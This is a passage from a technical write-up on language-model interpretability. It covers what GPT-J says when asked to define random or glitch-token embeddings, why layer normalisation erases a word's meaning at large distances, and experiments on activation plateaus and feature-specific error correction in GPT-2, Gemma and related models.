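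### Definitions of random vectors

In December 2023 Watkins surveyed GPT-J's definitions of non-token embeddings, which are vectors used in place of a token's embedding that don't correspond to any token. He chose 112 distances from the centroid, each about 13 per cent greater than the last, out to around 22,000. At each distance he drew 100 vectors in random directions, put each into the prompt `A typical definition of '<vector>' is "`, and had GPT-J complete the definition.

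| Distance from centroid | Typical definitions |
|---|---|
| 0 | a person who is not a member of a group |
| 0.5 | a person who is a member of a group or organization |
| about 1 | mostly group membership, with some power and authority, states of being, and being able to do something |
| just above 1 | also religious groups, royalty, exclusion, landscape features, holes and animals |
| 2 to 200 | also small, round, flat or pointed things, and pieces of metal, wood, stone or cloth |
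| above 500 | almost entirely members of a group with some common characteristic |

Watkins counted these themes by searching for strings of characters, so his counts are approximate. His list for landscape features includes "land", which also matches definitions about the Church of England, and his list for royalty includes "king", which also matches definitions about making holes. Unless he removed such matches by hand, both counts are too high.

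The definitions were most varied at distances of 5 to 10. Watkins found this surprising, because the real tokens lie at about 1.

He also tried two other prompts, one beginning "According to the dictionary" and the other naming the Oxford English Dictionary, with 50 vectors at each of 18 distances from the centroid. At a distance of 0.1, neither prompt produced a definition about groups. The first gave "'to be' or 'to become'" about 90 per cent of the time, and the second gave "'to be' or 'to have'" 95 per cent of the time, so the wording of the prompt largely determines the answer close to the centroid. Further out, the definitions resembled those from the original prompt, and at 10,000 more than three quarters described a member of some group.

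### Glitch tokens

GPT-J also gives stock definitions for some real tokens, including some glitch tokens. These are vocabulary entries, such as " SolidGoldMagikarp", that models often fail to repeat when asked. Researchers found them in early 2023 while clustering GPT-J's token embeddings, because the same strange strings kept appearing closest to the clusters' centres. These strings were the tokens nearest to the centroid of the whole vocabulary.

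The usual explanation is that the strings hardly occurred in the training text, so training hardly changed their embeddings. A comment on *LLMs Universally Learn a Feature Representing Token Frequency* describes a similar case in nanoGPT, a small model, where the two rarest tokens appeared only once or twice in training and ended up as large outliers.

An appendix to the first-letter study lists 57 glitch tokens with GPT-J's definitions. Of the tokens, 49 lie within 0.5 of the centroid, and 52 of the definitions describe a member or non-member of something. The list illustrates a pattern, so it may leave out glitch tokens that don't fit it.

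Fourteen of the tokens are almost the same distance from the centroid, between 0.061 and 0.065. This fits the usual explanation, because random vectors with the same spread have almost equal lengths in 4,096 dimensions, varying by only about 1 per cent. These tokens' offsets from the centroid may be left over from their random starting values. However, the centroid is 1.72 from the origin, so if the starting values were centred on the origin, training must have shifted these embeddings along with the rest of the vocabulary.

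GPT-J defines " gmaxwell", which lies further out at 0.67, as a well-known member of the Bitcoin community. The name is the username of a Bitcoin developer, so this embedding must have acquired some meaning. GPT-J gives stock definitions to a row of hyphens and two fragments of Japanese words, although all three tokens lie at ordinary distances, between 0.99 and 1.07. A row of hyphens has no dictionary definition, however well GPT-J has learned to use it. Stock definitions may therefore appear whenever the prompt gives GPT-J no meaning to define.

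OpenAI had not released GPT-3's embeddings, so Watkins could not examine them. Instead, he asked two versions of GPT-3 to define the glitch tokens. The answers were similar. GPT-3 defined one token as "a person who is not a Jew" and another as a small, usually round ornament. This suggests that GPT-3 has the same tendency, but it doesn't show where the embeddings of its glitch tokens lie.

### What layer normalisation does to a long vector

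Layer normalisation gives one reason why a long push removes a word's meaning. Let x be a token embedding and d a random direction of length 1, and push the embedding a distance m. Since d is nearly perpendicular to x, the new vector has a length of about √(‖x‖² + m²). Leaving aside the centring and the learned adjustments, the first layer reads

LN(x + m·d) ≈ 64 (x + m·d) / √(‖x‖² + m²)

As m grows, this approaches 64d, the input the layer would receive if x were absent. The original embedding's contribution has length 64‖x‖ / √(‖x‖² + m²), which is roughly proportional to 1/m for large m. The values below are for an embedding of length 2.

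| Length of push m | Original embedding after normalisation | Push after normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64 | 0 |
| 2 | 45 | 45 |
| 5 | 24 | 59 |
| 10 | 13 | 63 |
| 100 | 1.3 | 64 |

This explains why the word is lost, but not why the definitions are the same. The limit 64d is different for every direction d, so one might expect the definitions to differ too.

They mostly don't, probably because a random direction resembles no word in particular. A token's offset is the difference between its embedding and the centroid. This offset distinguishes the token from all the others and has a length of about 1, or 32 after normalisation. A long random vector, once normalised, typically has a component of only about 1 along any given token's offset. Even for the best match among 50,257 tokens, the component would be just over 4.

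Watkins's observations near the origin support the role of normalisation. GPT-J defines the origin as "a person who is a member of a group", but its definitions of random vectors only 0.05 from the origin are as varied as its definitions of vectors 1.7 from the centroid. Such a small change should make hardly any difference without normalisation, but normalisation in the first layer enlarges the tiny vector hundreds of times, so its random direction has a large effect.

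### What the residual stream changes

The argument so far covers only the first layer. If GPT-J passed the normalised vector to the next layer, each layer could add information to a vector of standard size, and the push might matter less in later layers.

GPT-J, however, normalises only the copy of the residual stream that a layer reads. Both parts of the layer read the same copy: attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. After L layers, the unnormalised vector at the altered position is

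x + m·d + a₁ + a₂ + … + a_L

where aᵢ is the output of layer i. These outputs stay bounded as m increases, so for very large m the next normalisation shrinks them roughly in proportion to 1/m, just as it shrinks x. Every layer reads almost the same vector at that position, and nothing that earlier layers worked out about the token has much effect on later ones.

The commenter jacob_drori described how this could lead to a stock definition. Suppose an early layer marks the altered position as containing the word to define, and a later layer uses this mark to locate the word. If the embedding is very long, normalisation shrinks the mark to almost nothing. The later layer then locates no word to define, much as it would if the embedding were zero. The commenter had not tested this and said the details might be wrong.

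One conjecture is that the two effects of normalisation also explain why definitions vary most at distances of 5 to 10. At a distance of 1, the first layer's input is still mostly the centroid, with a small random part. By a distance of 5, the random part has about 95 per cent of its maximum size after normalisation, while the layers' outputs are probably still large enough to matter. By 500, the push may have made those outputs very small. Jan Kulveit, another reader, conjectured instead that vectors at distances of 5 to 10 are typical of concepts that take several tokens to write, such as "spotted salamander".

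### Moving inwards, sideways and outwards

Watkins (2024), in *Mapping the semantic void II*, chose ten words that GPT-J defined well, including " broccoli", " radio" and " London", and moved each embedding along the straight line from the centroid through it. As the embeddings moved inwards, most of the definitions stopped relating to the word, often abruptly, at between 0.47 and 0.64 from the centroid. As they moved outwards, the ten words kept their meanings until distances of between about 120 and 230. GPT-J still described " broccoli" as an edible green vegetable at a distance of 145, more than 100 times as far out as any real token.

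Distance from the centroid therefore cannot by itself explain the definitions the model gives. *Mapping the semantic void III* (2024) confirms this with 1,000 random points between 0.9 and 1.1 from the centroid. These points are as far from the centroid as real tokens are, but they lie in directions where there is no token. The model gave definitions about membership for 62.9 per cent of them. Definitions about being able to do something, making something, or being in some state brought the total to 93.7 per cent.

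In the same post, Watkins tested sideways movement by taking ten words and adding 100 random vectors to each embedding at each of seven lengths, from 0.1 to 4.6. Most of the recognisable definitions lay within a distance of 3 or 4 from the original embedding, although traces of the meaning remained beyond 4.6. He then moved the altered embeddings back to their original distance from the centroid, keeping their new direction from it. After this change, almost no trace of the meaning remained beyond a distance of about 1 from the original embedding.

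The three results look unrelated, but normalisation suggests a common measure. Take the part of the altered vector that lies along the token's original offset, and divide its length by that of the whole vector. This gives the token's share of what the first layer reads. For an ordinary embedding it is about a half. When the embedding moves inwards to a distance r from the centroid, the share falls to

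r / √(1.72² + r²)

The words lost their meaning at distances of 0.47 to 0.64, which correspond to shares of 0.26 to 0.35. From these shares, one can calculate how far the embedding would have to move in other ways for its share to fall to the same level.

| Movement | Share falls to 0.26–0.35 at | Observed loss of meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Random push | a push of 2.1 to 3.2 | mostly by 3 or 4 |
| Random move at constant distance from the centroid | 0.8 to 1.0 from the token | almost complete beyond 1 |
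| Straight away from the centroid | never | about 120 to 230 |

The first two predictions agree well with what Watkins found, although he only roughly summarizes the sideways results. These predictions also explain why returning the altered embeddings to their original distance did more damage. Doing so shrinks the token's offset along with the random vector, but not the centroid's contribution, so the result looks more like the centroid.

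The third prediction fails completely. As an embedding moves straight outwards, its own offset makes up more of what the first layer reads, so the word should become easier to recognise. The residual stream may explain the failure, because the layers' outputs still shrink relative to the embedding even when the push is in the word's own direction. One test would be to take " broccoli" at a distance of 500 and shrink the whole vector to a length of 2. The first layer would read almost the same input, but the later layers' outputs would regain their usual weight. If GPT-J then described a vegetable again, the loss of those outputs would be the cause of the failure.

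The token's share does not fully explain the effects of shorter pushes either. Adding a letter with a push of 1.21 leaves the share at 0.43, so most words should have kept their meaning, but many of their definitions decayed. The loss of meaning may also depend partly on direction, with a push along a direction that the layers use doing more damage than a random push of the same length.

Watkins also moved step by step from one word to another, for all 45 pairs of the ten words in the second post. The definition usually switched about halfway. Between " radio" and " laundry", for example, GPT-J described a broadcast station at the midpoint, a place for buying and selling things one step later, and a place where clothes are washed the step after that. At the midpoint each word's share is about 0.27, near the level at which meaning disappears, which may explain why some pairs had a generic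 definition where the switch happened.

True mixtures were rare. Between " purple" and " trumpet", GPT-J described a large, showy flower with red or purple petals in the shape of a trumpet. Between " Laos" and " trumpet", it described an instrument in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia. But for most pairs, Watkins found a sharp border even when he took much smaller steps.

### The empty string

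Watkins first described the stock definitions as a crude "ontology", a scheme of basic categories arranged in shells around the centroid. Readers including Dmitry Vaintrob and the user leogao showed that such shells are nothing special. This removed one reason for Watkins's view, but it doesn't explain why the definitions concern groups and holes.

Joseph Miller raised the other main objection in the comments on *Mapping the semantic void*. The layers only ever read normalised vectors, so distances in the original space can be misleading. Watkins at first found it plausible that normalisation caused the vague definitions. He changed his mind after trying a prompt with nothing between the quotation marks:

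`A typical definition of '' would be '`

GPT-J's output again described it as a person who is a member of a group. Watkins argues in *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024) that this result rules out a central role for layer normalisation, because the prompt contains only ordinary tokens.

The result shows that GPT-J can produce a stock definition without an unnatural vector, but it doesn't rule out a role for normalisation when the vector is very long. A prompt can lack a recognisable word for several reasons: there is nothing between the quotation marks, the embedding has almost no offset of its own, or a long push has made its offset negligible by comparison. In each case, GPT-J has to complete the sentence from the remaining words, which are nearly the same.

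On this account, normalisation removes information about the word at large distances, and GPT-J writes a default answer instead. The wording of the definitions supports this. GPT-J's full definition of the empty string in the 2024 post is someone who belongs to a group whose members share "a common characteristic or trait". It gave the same definition, word for word, for " transistor" at distances between 140 and 214. The dependence on the prompt near the centroid also fits, since a different prompt should have a different default.

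At intermediate distances from the centroid, GPT-J's definitions vary with the vector, so the default can't fully explain its behavior. At a distance of 5, it defined one random vector as a small reconnaissance aircraft and another as the time of day when the sun is highest. These vectors belong to no token, but they must be close enough to something GPT-J has learned for it to affect the definition.

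### Where the default comes from

Part of the content probably comes from choosing the most probable token at every step. A commenter on *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* points out that this can produce a strangely specific phrase from unremarkable choices. "A person who is not a member of the" is vague enough to begin many definitions. "Church" is a natural next word, and few continuations of "members of the Church of" are as common as "England" or "Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", the official name of the Mormon church.

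An experiment with GPT-4's base version, which had not been trained to follow instructions, supports this. A colleague of Watkins had access to it. When the prompt contained the definition up to "Church" and tokens were sampled with some randomness, over 30 per cent of the completions named the Mormon church and almost all the others named the Church of England. The commenter predicted that sampling tokens in proportion to their probabilities would give a more representative set of definitions.

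Watkins doubts that the training text explains the themes, because the definitions rarely mention Roman Catholics, who far outnumber Anglicans. They also mention communist parties often but never the main American parties. But the relevant frequency is how often a name follows a phrase such as "a member of the", not how often it appears overall. A commenter notes that "member of the Communist Party" is a famous phrase from the McCarthy era.

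Another reader suggested why some definitions contradict themselves, such as "a thing that is not a thing". In this explanation, GPT-J begins with a common pattern for definitions, which it would normally complete with a detail about the word. Attention retrieves no such detail from the non-token's position, so GPT-J falls back on a simpler pattern and repeats a noun it has just written. The reader predicted that the repeated noun would become the top prediction in an earlier layer than the correct completion does for a real word.

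### Other models

The April 2024 post extended the survey to fifteen more base models from the GPT-2, Pythia, OpenLLaMa, Mistral and StableLM families. Watkins drew 50 random vectors at each of several distances, adjusting the distances for models whose tokens lie closer to or further from their centroid. Group membership was by far the most common theme across the models. Eight of the sixteen, including GPT-J, produced the same definition about not belonging to the Mormon church, and ten produced the equivalent for the Church of England. The post also lists thirteen models' definitions for the empty string, all of which describe a person who is or isn't a member of something.

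Some of the models learned from overlapping text, so they are not independent evidence. GPT-J and Pythia, for example, were both trained on versions of the Pile, a large text collection. This overlap alone could explain why the models share defaults. One reader tried the empty string on cosmo-1b, a model trained mostly on synthetic text, and got "the set of all functions from X to Y".

At very large distances, the output of GPT-2 and the three largest Pythia models broke down into nonsense and stray characters, while GPT-J, OpenLLaMa and StableLM still gave definitions about groups at 10,000. Normalisation limits the size of the layers' inputs in all of these models, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will treat an extreme vector as a missing word. The vector may instead interfere with the rest of the prompt, so that even the default answer disappears.

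## Why later layers absorb small perturbations

Many small changes to a token's embedding don't change GPT-J's answers. Reflecting the first-letter component leaves three quarters of its first-letter answers unchanged, and a push of 0.30 hardly affects a definition. One possible reason is that later layers shrink small disturbances before they reach the output. Researchers have observed this in other language models. As they move an early activation away from its normal value, the activations near the output barely change at first and then change sharply. The range where they barely change is called an activation plateau.

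### The plateau experiment

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, studied GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. They ran the model on ten-token snippets of web text and took the activation at the last position after the first layer. They rotated this vector towards a random direction in small steps, keeping its length constant, and ran the remaining layers on each rotated version. They measured the distance between the perturbed and original activations after the last layer, and the KL divergence between the two next-token predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ.

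The KL divergence barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, then rose steeply. This is a large rotation, close to the typical angle between two activations at this point in the model. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical activation length of about 56 and an average distance of about 40 between two activations, which implies an angle of about 42 degrees if their lengths are equal.

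Heimersheim and Mendel then repeated the procedure from artificial starting points, drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. The output began to change as soon as they moved away from these points. The flat stretch therefore occurs around vectors that the model computes from text, not around every vector of similar size. They acknowledge that GPT-2 may just behave strangely on unnatural inputs, in a way that happens to match a theoretical prediction.

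### Stable regions

A random direction leads away from a real activation but towards nothing in particular. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, instead moved in a straight line from one real activation to another. Let A and B be the activations after the first layer, at the last position, for two prompts. The experimenters replaced A with

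A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. For each value they measured how far the final activation had moved, as a fraction of its total movement at α = 1.

In Qwen2-0.5B, the curve for "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same sentence ending in "in" was flat near both ends, with a sharp jump between them. For "She opened the dusty book and a cloud of mist" and the version ending in "dust", the curve was almost straight. Janiak and colleagues conclude that the two house prompts lie in different stable regions, within which the output hardly changes, while the "mist" and "dust" prompts probably share one.

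The straight curve can hide a plateau because it shows movement relative to the full movement between the two prompts' outputs. If the outputs are nearly the same, the full movement is small, and dividing by it hides how flat the curve is. The comparison also covers only three pairs of each kind, and the contrast was weaker in larger Qwen2 models. Janiak and colleagues suggest that more capable models make more precise predictions even for very similar prompts.

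A broader test used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was steeper in larger models. In untrained models with random weights, the curves were close to straight. They became steeper as training went on, although the curves for the one-billion-parameter OLMo model stopped changing earlier than those for the seven-billion-parameter one. The plateaus therefore develop during training and aren't a product of the architecture alone.

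Maps of planes through three real activations showed the same development. Early in training, the output changed gradually across the plane, and later it formed large, stable regions with sharp borders. Moving between two dissimilar prompts typically crossed one border, while hundreds or thousands of the gates in the last layer changed sign. Each sign change marks a small change in how the network computes its output, so a stable region contains many such changes, but their combined effect on the output is slight.

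Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma, and they don't explain the exception. Later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, so the exception doesn't hold for the whole family.

### Where the plateaus form

Researchers located the source of the plateaus more precisely in GPT-2 Large, which has 36 layers. They interpolated from the activation for "The house was big" to the one for "The house was in" and recorded the result after every later layer. Each layer made the plateaus flatter and the jump between them sharper. Starting the interpolation in a later layer gave a smoother curve, because fewer layers remained to sharpen it. Early layers had a somewhat stronger effect than the same number of late layers.

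Either attention or the feed-forward network (MLP) in each layer could be responsible. To test them separately, the experimenters froze one at a time, fixing its output to its average over all steps of the interpolation. Freezing attention changed the curves only slightly. Freezing the MLPs removed the plateaus completely, so the plateaus require the MLPs to respond to the changing activation.

A version of GPT-2 without layer normalisation had almost the same plateaus, so they are a different effect from the saturation that layer normalisation causes after very long pushes. But this version was an ordinary GPT-2 trained further after the normalisation was removed, so its MLPs might have learned to do something that normalisation usually does.

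#### How sensitivities multiply

A layer's sensitivity at a given input is the amount by which its output moves when the input moves slightly. For vectors it is a matrix J, the Jacobian, because the answer depends on direction. By the chain rule, a small change Δ in an early activation becomes

J_L · J_(L−1) · … · J_1 · Δ

after L layers. Slightly low sensitivities multiply into a very low one, and slightly high sensitivities into a very high one.

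A one-dimensional example shows how this produces a plateau. Let t be the position between activation A (t = 0) and activation B (t = 1), and suppose every layer moves it to 3t² − 2t³. This curve is flat at both ends and has a slope of 1.5 in the middle.

| Starting position | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
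| 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.995 |

A point that starts 30 per cent of the way to B ends up almost exactly at A, while two points on opposite sides of the middle move far apart. Four layers together produce a nearly sharp threshold, although no single layer has a sharp one. Across layers in GPT-2 Large, the MLPs' sensitivity consistently peaked at the point on the path where the output jumped. This sensitivity was measured as the overall size of the Jacobian, which doesn't show whether the MLPs were sensitive in the direction of the interpolation.

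#### Cancelling a perturbation

Layers only add to the residual stream, so a perturbation stays there unless a later layer adds something that cancels it. If each of GPT-J's 28 layers cancelled a tenth of what was left, about 5 per cent of the original perturbation would remain at the end. A perturbation can also lose influence without being cancelled, if later layers add so much that it becomes a small part of the total.

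*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) provides evidence of cancellation by injecting a steering vector into the residual stream and comparing each later layer with an undisturbed run. The cosine similarity between the two streams returned towards 1, which could happen under either explanation. But the difference between the streams along the injected direction also decayed exponentially. Adding more material to both streams would not reduce that difference, so the later layers must have written output that opposed the injected vector.

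*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) tested a much larger perturbation, but only in a narrow part of the residual stream closely tied to the next-token prediction. The experimenters rotated this part by just over 100 degrees about an eighth of the way through ten models. On one set of prompts, the seven dense models, which use every parameter for every token, brought it back to within 2 degrees of its original direction by the second-to-last layer. Recovery was weaker in models that use only some of their parameters for each token, and on a more varied set of prompts a deviation of about 30 degrees remained in GPT-OSS 120B. Later layers may have rebuilt the lost information from the rest of the stream, which the rotation left unchanged, much as GPT-J recovers a first letter from other parts of an embedding.

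### Noise from features that share dimensions

Multiplying sensitivities explains how a plateau can form, but not why training would produce one. Heimersheim and Mendel's motivation for their experiment was the theory of superposition, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. The feature directions then can't all be perpendicular, so each active feature also produces a small unwanted signal, called interference, along the directions of others.

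Small overlaps between feature directions can add up quickly. Heimersheim and Mendel assume that around 100 of some 20,000 features are active at a time. If those 100 have equal strength and random directions in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, any two directions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.036, and 100 such overlaps with random signs combine to about 0.36. The signal a layer reads for an inactive feature would then be about a third as strong as for an active one.

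If the layer computed with this reading, it would pass noisy features to the next layer, which would add more noise. Hänni and colleagues therefore argued on theoretical grounds that a network computing in superposition has to suppress weak signals and preserve strong ones (the error-correction hypothesis). An MLP could do this with a simple threshold, responding to a feature only when its reading exceeds some minimum.

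The hypothesis accounts for plateaus around real activations because a short push in a random direction spreads over thousands of features and brings none above its threshold. It also predicts that a push along a single feature will end the plateau sooner, because all of the push goes into that feature.

A reader of Heimersheim and Mendel's post objected that the results don't require superposition. A model that performs well must give similar outputs for similar inputs, so its outputs should be stable around activations from real text. If it also reads information along particular directions, pushes along those directions will change its output more than random pushes. Heimersheim agreed that the experiment can't establish superposition, but replied that a need for stable outputs doesn't explain how the layers achieve them. He thought some form of error correction was still necessary, though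 not necessarily the kind described in the theory of superposition.

Giglemiani and colleagues tested whether a mixture of features is enough to produce a plateau. They built synthetic activations for GPT-2 small from the latents of a sparse autoencoder. In one version, they replaced each active latent of a real activation with another that was active about equally often. In a second, they also reproduced the angles between the strongest latent and the others. Both kinds had less pronounced plateaus than real activations, although the second came closer. The autoencoder's reconstruction error explained little of the gap. If thresholds on individual features fully explained plateaus, and the latents were the right features, the synthetic activations should have been about as stable as real ones.

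### Choosing a fair comparison direction

Heimersheim and Mendel also reported that GPT-2 was more sensitive to pushes towards another real activation than to pushes towards an artificial one with the same statistics. They took this as support for the second prediction, since the difference between two real activations should consist of a limited number of features.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024) found in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that it is unfair to compare pushing an activation towards a target with pushing it along a sparse autoencoder direction. Moving an activation x towards a target y means adding a multiple of y − x, which subtracts part of x and so weakens features already present as well as adding new ones. Adding a sparse autoencoder direction involves no such built-in subtraction.

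They proposed two new baselines that don't contain x, the difference between two unrelated real activations and the difference between two artificial ones. They pushed activations in the sixth layer of GPT-2 small along each direction, for about two million tokens, and found that the two new baselines had nearly the same effect. Both had less effect than the corresponding directions that subtracted x. Heimersheim and Mendel's post now has a note expressing less confidence in the original result.

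However, both of the original directions contained −x, so the subtraction alone can't explain the difference between them unless it made up a larger share of one than of the other. The correction may also matter less in the original setting, since Lee (2024) reports in a forum post on the same experiments that for pushes in the second layer, removing the subtraction made only a minimal difference to the distance measured in the last layer.

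Whether sparse autoencoder latents have an unusually large effect also depends on the baseline. All the latent directions that Lee and Heimersheim tested had more effect than a uniformly random direction. But real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a uniformly random direction mostly points where they hardly vary. The difference between two artificial activations follows the real pattern of variation, and compared with that baseline, some latent directions had more effect and others less. Latents from autoencoders with fewer active latents at a time had the most effect. Lee suggests in a forum post that these latents may be better aligned with the directions in which activations vary most.

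The new baselines also resolved an earlier puzzle about why replacing a GPT-2 activation with an autoencoder's reconstruction disturbs the model's predictions much more than a uniformly random error of the same size. Compared with these baselines, the reconstruction error no longer looked unusually harmful, although the result varied between layers. These results are averages over many tokens, which can hide whether individual curves have a flat stretch.

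### Comparing features with their mixtures

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids some of these difficulties by comparing each direction with mixtures that include it. If a network has a separate threshold for each feature, a push split between two features should have to be longer than a push along either one to cross a threshold.

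They perturbed Gemma-2-9B in its second layer by rotating the activation at constant length, as in the GPT-2 experiment, and measured how far the activation in the second-to-last layer moved, taking the median over 30 short pieces of web text. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest rotation at which this movement exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, they found the largest movement each direction could cause and set the threshold at half the smaller value.

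Some of the directions they tested came from contrasts between prompts. For gender, for example, they averaged the difference in activations across 30 matched sentence pairs, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They built 33 such directions, for 14 concepts, 10 natural languages and 9 programming languages, and used the 318 pairs of directions whose cosine similarity was below 0.1.

For a mixture of two perpendicular directions, an angle φ sets the proportions, with 0 degrees for only the first direction and 90 degrees for only the second. Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles of the pure directions and α that of the mixture. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the exponent p in

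(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)^p + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)^p = 1

The solutions trace a superellipse, a curve that is a circle when p = 2, bulges outwards for larger p, and approaches a square as p goes to infinity. For wealth and gender, the best fit was p = 2.40, and the measured points were on average 1.2 per cent away from the curve.

The formula also gives the cost of mixing. For an equal mixture, φ is 45 degrees. If both pure directions break the plateau at the same angle, then

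sin α / sin α₁ = 2^(1/2 − 1/p)

The ratio is 1 for p = 2 and about 1.41 for a square. The last column of the table gives the sine of the extra rotation that an equal mixture would need, calculated from the average exponents.

| Type of direction | Mean p (95% interval) | Median p | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 2.30 | 6.2% |
| SAE latents | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 2.19 | 4.3% |
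| MELBO | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.16 | 3.3% |
| Random differences | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | 2.02 | 0.8% |
| Principal components | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | 1.97 | 0.5% |
| Uniformly random | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | 2.02 | 0.5% |

The SAE latents are the most active ones from a public autoencoder. MELBO searches, without labels, for the directions with the largest effect on later layers. The random differences are averages over randomly paired activations, so they resemble contrastive directions but have no common concept. The principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

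The exponents for candidate features are only modestly higher than those for the controls. Even for contrastive directions, mixing raises the required push by only about 6 per cent, compared with 41 per cent if the thresholds were fully independent. The MELBO result is the least certain because its interval almost reaches 2.

#### Why p = 2 privileges no direction

The fitted curve comes from a model in which the response to a perturbation v depends on the sum

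w₁|f₁·v|^p + w₂|f₂·v|^p + …

where each f is a direction of length 1 and each weight w is the network's sensitivity to it. Take two perpendicular directions with weights of 1. A push of length 1 along either gives a sum of 1. An equal mixture of the same length has a component of 1/√2 along each, so for p = 2 the sum is ½ + ½ = 1, the same as before. Every other mixture also gives 1, and nothing in the response reveals which two directions the model started from. For p = 4, the equal mixture gives only ¼ + ¼ = ½.

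Unequal weights still don't let the network respond more strongly to every feature than to every mixture. With weights of 4 and 1 and p = 2, the pure directions give 4 and 1, while the equal mixture gives 2.5, which is more than the second feature. The sum for p = 2 can be written as vᵀAv, where the matrix A has at most as many independent sensitive directions as the residual stream has dimensions. Under superposition, there are more features than dimensions.

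An exponent above 2 removes this restriction but does not guarantee that every feature stands out. For example, with p = 4 and feature weights of 4 and 1, an equal mixture of the two features gives 1.25, more than the 1 from the weaker feature alone.

A network without thresholds should also give p = 2. If later layers responded linearly, the movement near the output would be the length of Jv. The square of that length is vᵀJᵀJv, which also has the form vᵀAv. The higher exponents are therefore evidence that later layers respond nonlinearly to these directions.

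#### How strong the controls are

Two of the three controls, the random directions and the random differences, were likely to give p ≈ 2 whatever the network does. An equal mixture of two uniformly random directions is also uniformly random, so on average it should break the plateau at about the same angle. Nearly the same is true of the random differences, because a mixture of two has the same statistics as either one. These two controls do show that the fitting procedure doesn't produce high exponents by itself. The principal components are more informative because they are specific directions whose mixtures could have behaved differently.

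Further checks support the main result. As Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim gradually rotated contrastive directions towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The mean exponent for contrastive directions stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across five other models from different families, perturbations in other layers, and other measures of the response.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also applied the test to a small artificial network with known features that removes noise from its input. True features had exponents between 3 and 3.4, while directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them had exponents of only 2.3 to 2.6. The values measured in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of directions whose true exponents are higher. The artificial network has two layers and an unusual activation function, and they place little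 weight on its exact values.

#### What a high exponent does not establish

The formula for the exponent divides by each direction's own plateau-breaking angle, so the exponent doesn't measure how sensitive the model is to that direction. In preliminary tests on the same model, contrastive directions ended the plateau much earlier than random ones, while SAE latents mostly behaved like random directions. An SAE latent's exponent can therefore stand out from those of its mixtures even if the latent doesn't have an unusually strong effect.

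Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also give other explanations. Plateaus may reflect a general robustness acquired in training, with broad basins around ordinary activations, rather than error correction. Or real activations may lie on a curved surface of lower dimension, and later layers may return nearby points to it without treating individual features separately. The second explanation resembles the proposal by Xu and colleagues that steering becomes unreliable as it moves activations off such a surface. Under either explanation, the difference between contrastive directions and the controls would need another cause.

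In preliminary experiments, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried to find features by searching for directions with high exponents, but the search returned directions that didn't otherwise behave like features. They conclude that p > 2 appears to be necessary for a feature but not sufficient.

### What carries over to first letters

None of these experiments used GPT-J or altered a token embedding along a first-letter direction. But plateaus occur in Pythia, whose layers are arranged like GPT-J's, so GPT-J probably has them too. Pythia's plateaus are sharper the earlier the perturbation enters the network, and an embedding is the earliest place to intervene. Plateaus could therefore help explain why projection and reflection leave most of GPT-J's answers unchanged.

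However, the letter results could also occur without a plateau. The experiment recorded only the top letter, so a large lead could shrink steadily from the start without changing the answer. On a plateau, the lead would hardly change at first and then collapse. Recording the logits of all 26 letters in small steps of k could distinguish the two patterns. The rise in GPT-J's error rate from 3.3 to 25.2 per cent between k = 0 and k = 2 can't distinguish them, because it combines tokens with different thresholds and doesn't show how the lead changes for any one token.

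Watkins found sharp borders when he moved from one word's embedding to another's, and these look more like stable regions. But GPT-J output the most probable token at every step, so its output would switch suddenly even if the two probabilities crossed gradually. The activations near the output would show whether the change inside the network was equally sudden.

Converting k to an angle allows a rough comparison between the two experiments. The example token with a first-letter component of 0.10 turns by about 6 degrees at k = 2, 14 degrees at k = 5 and 57 degrees at k = 29. GPT-J's answers most often changed around k = 5, and the example token's 14 degrees there is well within the 40 degrees of random rotation that GPT-2 small tolerated. This fits the prediction that the plateau ends sooner for perturbations along directions the model uses. The support is weak because the 0.10 is invented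 and the two experiments measure different things in different models.

The altered token's position in the prompt also matters. The plateau experiments perturbed the last position and measured the result there, so the MLPs could act on the disturbed vector directly and attention played little part. In the first-letter prompt, the altered token comes before the end, so attention has to carry the letter to the position where GPT-J answers. The perturbation could shrink at the token's own position, or attention might fail to pick it up, and the final answer would look the same in either case.

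The size of the change in the final activation does not always predict whether a particular answer changes. A push may reverse the order of two letters while moving the final activation only slightly, or move it a long way without affecting the letter. When researchers steered Qwen3-1.7B from English towards Mandarin, however, the output began to change at about the same angle as the later activations. The share of Mandarin peaked at around 80 per cent near 20 degrees.

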